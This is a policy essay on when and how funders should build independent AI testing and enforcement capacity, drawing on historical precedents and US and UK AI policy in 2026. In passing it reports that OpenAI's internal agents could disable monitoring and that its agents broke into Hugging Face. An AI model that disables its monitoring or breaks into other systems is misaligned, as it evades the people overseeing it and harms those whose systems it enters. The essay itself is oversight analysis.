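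The campaign by Brazil's federal prosecutors against illegal deforestation in Pará shows how public evidence can lead to enforcement. In 2009 they sued ranches and slaughterhouses and warned supermarkets that they could be liable for buying the beef. Satellite images showed who had cleared land. Major slaughterhouses soon agreed to stop buying from ranches with illegal clearing. Holly Gibbs and colleagues (2016) found that the share of direct suppliers to JBS, the largest meatpacker, with recent deforestation fell from 36 percent in 2009 to 4 percent in 2013.

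The effect on the forest was much smaller. Ranchers could raise calves on newly cleared land and sell them through a ranch with a clean record, and the slaughterhouses did not check that far back. A later study by Jennifer Alix-Garcia and Gibbs found that this leakage undermined the agreements. AI enforcers could have a similar problem if they monitored the models a company sells but not those it uses internally.

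A president can still weaken the system because he chooses the prosecutor general, who alone can charge him and many other senior politicians. He has far less influence over the thousands of tenured prosecutors below. Few countries could create such a service quickly, but those that already have independent prosecutors could authorize them to bring AI cases and use a testing institute's results.

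### How secrecy stops evidence from reaching enforcers

A testing institute can help an outside enforcer prove what a model did, that the developer knew about a danger, or that the developer's public claims were false. Without such evidence, enforcers depend on what companies admit. California's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own reports, including a report that its internal agents could disable monitoring. If a company's disclosures keep leading to lawsuits, it will probably publish less.

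H.R. 9363 would largely close this route. Under the June draft, CAISI could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. A developer would surely argue that a lawsuit demanding new safety practices counts as regulation. If CAISI learned of a dangerous fault from a developer's files, California might have to discover it independently.

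The secrecy is useful because developers share information with CAISI voluntarily and would share less if it led to fines. American aviation has a similar system that works well. NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally does not use them to punish people. But that regulator also has inspectors and can ground an aircraft. CAISI has no such powers, and no other American body inspects AI developers in the same way.

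A better law could keep what companies volunteer confidential while leaving the results of CAISI's own tests of publicly available models open to the public. The June draft may already allow this, since its restrictions cover only information that comes from a developer. The law could also let CAISI share serious findings confidentially with attorneys general. The FRONTIER Act moves in this direction, since it exempts auditors' reports from public records requests but participating states would receive them.

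### The case against insulation

Deciding how much risk to accept from AI is partly a political choice, and voters should be able to remove the people who make it. The FRONTIER Act would in effect give this choice to private auditing firms, which must judge whether a model's expected benefits, such as new medicines and economic growth, outweigh its catastrophic risks, including possible deaths. Elected politicians could reduce this problem by setting the acceptable level of risk themselves and leaving only the measurements to experts.

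Independent enforcers can also abuse their position. Brazilian prosecutors were widely praised for Operation Car Wash, a corruption investigation that sent former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva to prison. Leaked messages later showed them coordinating with the judge, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the judge had been biased. Fixed terms also carry a risk, because they protect whoever holds the post. If a government hostile to regulation appoints an AI regulator's director just before losing an election, the new government may be unable to replace that person for years.

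Fixed duties can waste scarce staff. In 2003 the US government complained that lawsuits over missed deadlines were using up the money it had for protecting endangered species, so judges and campaigners were in effect choosing which species came first. AI changes much faster, so a test that Congress required in 2026 might be useless by 2028. A safer law would require a published test of every major model and let the testers choose the method.

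Making a regulator independent of ministers can give industry more influence over it. Fees from companies now make up almost half of the FDA's budget, and the agency negotiates their terms with those companies every five years. An AI regulator funded this way would depend on far fewer companies. H.R. 9363 would require CAISI to consult AI developers, but not consumer groups or independent researchers, before publishing any standard. A fixed levy and published records of meetings would help, but companies will always have more time and money than the public to spend on influencing a specialised agency.

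A determined majority can repeal any of these protections, as Indonesia's parliament did when it ended the KPK's independence. But repeal requires a public vote, whereas a minister can block a report privately. Under H.R. 9363, CAISI would close after five years if Congress did nothing, so its opponents would not need a vote to end it.

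## Whether to build capacity before leaders are willing

Reluctant leaders seldom pass the laws that would make an oversight body hard to ignore. A funder can pay for a body anyway, hoping that an accident or an election will create political will, or hold the money until leaders are willing. Funding early makes sense if expertise takes longer to develop than political will. It is a mistake if the body deteriorates while unused, or if its existence makes leaders less likely to act.

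### Experts who were ready for a disaster

In autumn 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent. No law required its maker to check that it was safe. The FDA could seize the bottles only because they were mislabeled. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none.

FDA officials had been pressing for a stronger law since 1933, but their bill had stalled in Congress. The agency also had inspectors and chemists, who tracked down most of the medicine that people had not yet taken. Within weeks, the government's report on the deaths recommended controls on new drugs before sale, and the law passed in June 1938 required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling them. The deaths created the political will to act, but officials had most of a bill ready and could explain what had gone wrong.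 Without that, Congress might have settled for banning one solvent.

Experts at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, were just as ready but did not get their way. In May 1998 the agency asked for views on whether to regulate privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve objected. That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a fund with enormous derivatives positions, came so close to collapse that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue by private banks.

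This was much the kind of accident that Brooksley Born, the CFTC's head, had worried about. The following month Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from writing new rules on these contracts, and in 2000 it exempted most of them from regulation. It reversed that decision only in 2010, after the far larger financial crisis of 2008.

The CFTC did not obviously have less expertise than the FDA. But few voters noticed the rescue because the banks had paid for it, and the country's most respected economic officials still opposed regulation. An accident that frightens specialists may not lead to regulation if the people with the final say can safely ignore it.

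### Whether findings can create political will

British scientists began measuring the ozone layer over Antarctica in the 1950s, long before it was a political issue. In 1985 they published evidence that it was thinning drastically every spring. The British government was then among the more reluctant in Europe to restrict the chemicals responsible, which a large British company made. But other governments and the public could read the findings, and in 1987 countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production.

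The discovery of the ozone hole was only one cause of the Montreal Protocol. Talks had already begun, nobody had yet proved why the ozone was thinning, and manufacturers were working on substitutes. But the discovery alarmed the public during the talks, and it came from a programme that wasn't set up to change policy.

A British fire test in 2001 had no such effect. Researchers working for the government tested the kind of aluminium and plastic panel that builders later put on Grenfell Tower in London, where a fire killed 72 people in 2017. The panel burned violently in the test. The public inquiry's final report, in 2024, found that officials kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules.

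Good technical work probably creates political will mainly when people outside the responsible ministry can see it. A funder who expects findings to make a minister bolder is therefore relying on their publication. At CAISI, officials stopped publication within a few days.

### What an unused body can cost

A body that tests models can give leaders a reason to do nothing else. The draft AI bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have written existing federal AI programmes into law and overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The override covered state rules on how companies build models, but not general privacy and consumer protection laws (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

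Companies have a reasonable case for a single set of rules. But the draft would have overridden the states, which can sue, in exchange for funding CAISI, a federal centre that can't give orders. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, so Congress can now fund CAISI without overriding the states.

Britain may be another example, since it has had a respected institute for three years and still has no AI law. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. But it is hard to show that AISI caused the delay, because without it Britain might have had neither a law nor any testers.

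Expertise can also disappear before anyone needs it. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after more than 20 years of operation, to save about $22 million a year. Its analysts dispersed, and later campaigns to reopen it failed.

Staff who stay may grow too close to the industry. In 2010 an inspector general reported that federal offshore drilling inspectors in Louisiana had accepted meals and sports tickets from oil companies. One had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. This happens at busy regulators too, but inspectors have less reason to turn down an industry job if their agency doesn't act on their findings.

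A funder who pays for testers has less money to spend on changing leaders' incentives. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reports that the AI industry's main campaign group lost the only competitive race it entered in November, while groups favouring AI safety did well. Hashim expects this to make legislators fear the industry less. Because the election was a landslide, it is hard to tell what campaign money achieved. American charities cannot legally pay for election campaigns, but they can pay for lawsuits, journalism and research on legislation, which also affect how much inaction hurts a politician.

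### A worked example

Suppose a team costs 50 million a year and takes two years to build, and that each year there is a 25 percent chance that leaders become willing to enforce. If they do, they become willing halfway through the year and stay willing.

The chance that leaders become willing within two years is 1 − (0.75 × 0.75), or 44 percent. In those cases, a team started today would be 18 months or six months late. In the other 56 percent, it would be ready before leaders are. A team started only once leaders are willing would always be two years late.

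On average, starting today avoids about 1.5 years of delay. It also means funding the team for an average of 3.5 years before leaders are willing, which costs 175 million. Starting today is therefore worthwhile if each year without enforcement causes more than about 114 million in harm.

| Yearly chance that leaders become willing | Chance that they do so before the team is ready | Average delay avoided by starting today | Average extra cost | Yearly harm at which starting today breaks even |
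| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 10% | 1.9 years | 975 million | 513 million |
| 10% | 19% | 1.8 years | 475 million | 263 million |
| 25% | 44% | 1.5 years | 175 million | 114 million |
| 50% | 75% | 1.1 years | 75 million | 67 million |

If a year's delay causes 200 million in harm, the funder should start today if the chance of leaders becoming willing is 25 percent, but wait if it is 10 percent. A higher chance favours starting early because the funder pays for a shorter wait, even though the team is late more often.

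A small core team may be a better choice than building the full team now or waiting until leaders are willing. Suppose 10 million a year pays for a core of specialists who take six months to hire and would cut the time to build the full team from two years to one. If there is a 25 percent chance each year that leaders become willing, the core costs 35 million on average and saves a year of delay, so it breaks even if a year's delay does 35 million of harm. Building the full team now costs another 140 million and saves about six more months, which is worthwhile only if a year's delay does more than about 264 million of harm. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a few specialists can halve the building time.

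The team may also change the yearly chance. If its published findings raise that chance from 25 to 30 percent once the team is working, the full team breaks even at about 92 million instead of 114 million. If the team gives leaders an excuse not to act and the chance falls to 20 percent, the break-even figure rises to about 181 million.

Leaders may also lose interest after becoming willing. If they do so after 18 months, a team started only once they became willing will not be ready in time. A team started today would have a three-in-four chance of being ready for at least part of those 18 months.

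The harm of delay is the hardest number to estimate, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about it most. Someone who thinks an advanced model could soon cause a catastrophe will estimate the harm at far more than any figure in the table and want the full team now, even at poor odds, while someone who expects occasional fraud and embarrassment will prefer to have just the core team or to wait.

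### After the break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the kind of event that people who build capacity early are waiting for. At a House hearing the next day, Obernolte said the incident underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission, according to FedScoop. On July 23, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. They were able to act so quickly partly because they had published a draft in June.

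The AI companies' staff and leaders then asked for limits on their own industry. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On September 12, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

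President Trump responded on September 29 with a voluntary pact and a request for "tremendous self-policing". By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their appeals on November 30. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block training or releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe the result of the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal as "no new laws, no real enforcement". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", saying that large companies could afford to comply and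 small ones could not.

The companies' actions are more informative than their essays. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A delay like this sets a company back in a close race, but Anthropic chose how long to wait and can resume training at any time, so the delay does not replace enforcement.

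CAISI's budget did not grow, because a stopgap law signed in September kept federal funding at 2026 levels until December 11, as Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) explains. The Senate committee's 2027 spending bill would give NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $1.1 billion, partly to keep the country at the forefront of AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists no separate figure for CAISI. In the spring, before the break-in, the House version proposed cutting NIST's main research budget by $119 million from its 2026 level, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

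Britain moved much faster on funding than on legal powers. On October 24 it announced another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It was still only "examining stronger legal protections", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

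The enforcers that acted against companies in 2026 mostly used powers they already had. The EU's enforcement powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure because legislators had set the date two years earlier, and California sued under general laws. This is good evidence for passing laws early. It is weaker evidence for hiring early, since CAISI had capable testers in July but they had little influence.

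### What the November elections changed

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called these issues a crucial or major factor. Hashim nevertheless thinks AI did not decide the result, which leaves the new majority freer to turn to other issues.

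From January, Democrats will control hearings and subpoenas. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The companies may take such requests more seriously once those leaders can compel answers. A new House caucus on AI safety has seven Republicans among its 26 founding members, according to Smalley (2026), *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. The caucus plans to brief members quickly after AI incidents, a modest form of capacity that Congress can build for itself.

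Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, perhaps with Trump's signature, but National Law Review says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a Trump veto. Democrats are also divided, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

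Social media is a discouraging precedent. According to a Casey Newton column summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), public concern rose sharply after the 2016 election, but Congress never passed meaningful regulation and left oversight of the platforms mostly to judges and juries.

The worked example treats leaders as a single person who is either willing or not. In 2026 many legislators, state officials and even company executives became more willing, while the White House's position changed little. The same administration will control federal enforcement until January 2029, so a strong law passed in 2027 could still depend on reluctant officials. A funder estimating the odds should ask whether the specific official who must sign an order is willing to do so.

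For American funders, this favours building capacity in Congress and the states first. Democrats won the attorney general's office from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and the new attorneys general are likely to need technical help soon. If a funder had started a shared testing team in 2024, it would be ready to help them, but one started now might not be ready until 2028 or 2029.

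### What to pay for first

When political will is low, a funder should start with things that are cheap and long-lasting, and fund a large team last.

1. Pay lawyers and former officials to draft bills, publication rules and deadlines. A good draft costs little to keep, and legislators may want one within days of an accident.
2. Secure a way for findings to get out. This could be a written right to publish by a fixed date, or a home for the testers outside the leader's control, such as a legislature's audit office or a university.
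3. Hire a small permanent core to test models that are already on sale, which needs nobody's permission. Its members should also keep a list of people they could recruit quickly.
4. Give technical help to those who can use the findings, such as prosecutors, attorneys general and legislative committees.
5. Pay for the large team only after officials have acted on at least one serious finding at some cost to themselves, or have accepted binding deadlines for doing so.

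A country with independent prosecutors who already want AI cases could move the fourth item ahead of the third. A funder who thinks a catastrophe is likely within a few years has a good reason to build the large team sooner, but should still first make sure that its findings can get out, because otherwise the testers might discover the danger and be unable to warn anyone.

### When to stop paying

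A funder should write down the conditions for stopping in the original agreement, because it will be harder to set them once it knows and likes the staff. Five developments would each justify at least a pause:

- For a year, nobody outside the leader's control has seen any of the body's serious findings.
- Officials cite the body as a reason to block or override other enforcers.
- Half of the core specialists leave within a year, especially if they go to companies they were testing.
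- The government cuts its own contribution as the funder's grows.
- An accident or a new leader removes the usual excuse for inaction, and officials still make the important decisions without the body's findings.

The last condition is probably the most serious, because the hope of such a moment was the reason for building early. CAISI came close to meeting it in 2026, since its regular reports on American models did not resume after the break-in. But giving up on CAISI in December would be premature. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the new Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staffing have affected CAISI's capacity and independence, and hearings on those questions could bring its work back into public view. If CAISI still cannot publish by the end of 2027, more money for its tests will be hard to justify.

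Stopping does not have to waste what the staff have learned. The agreement can name another body, perhaps in a different country, to receive the test tools and records, and that body could offer the specialists jobs.
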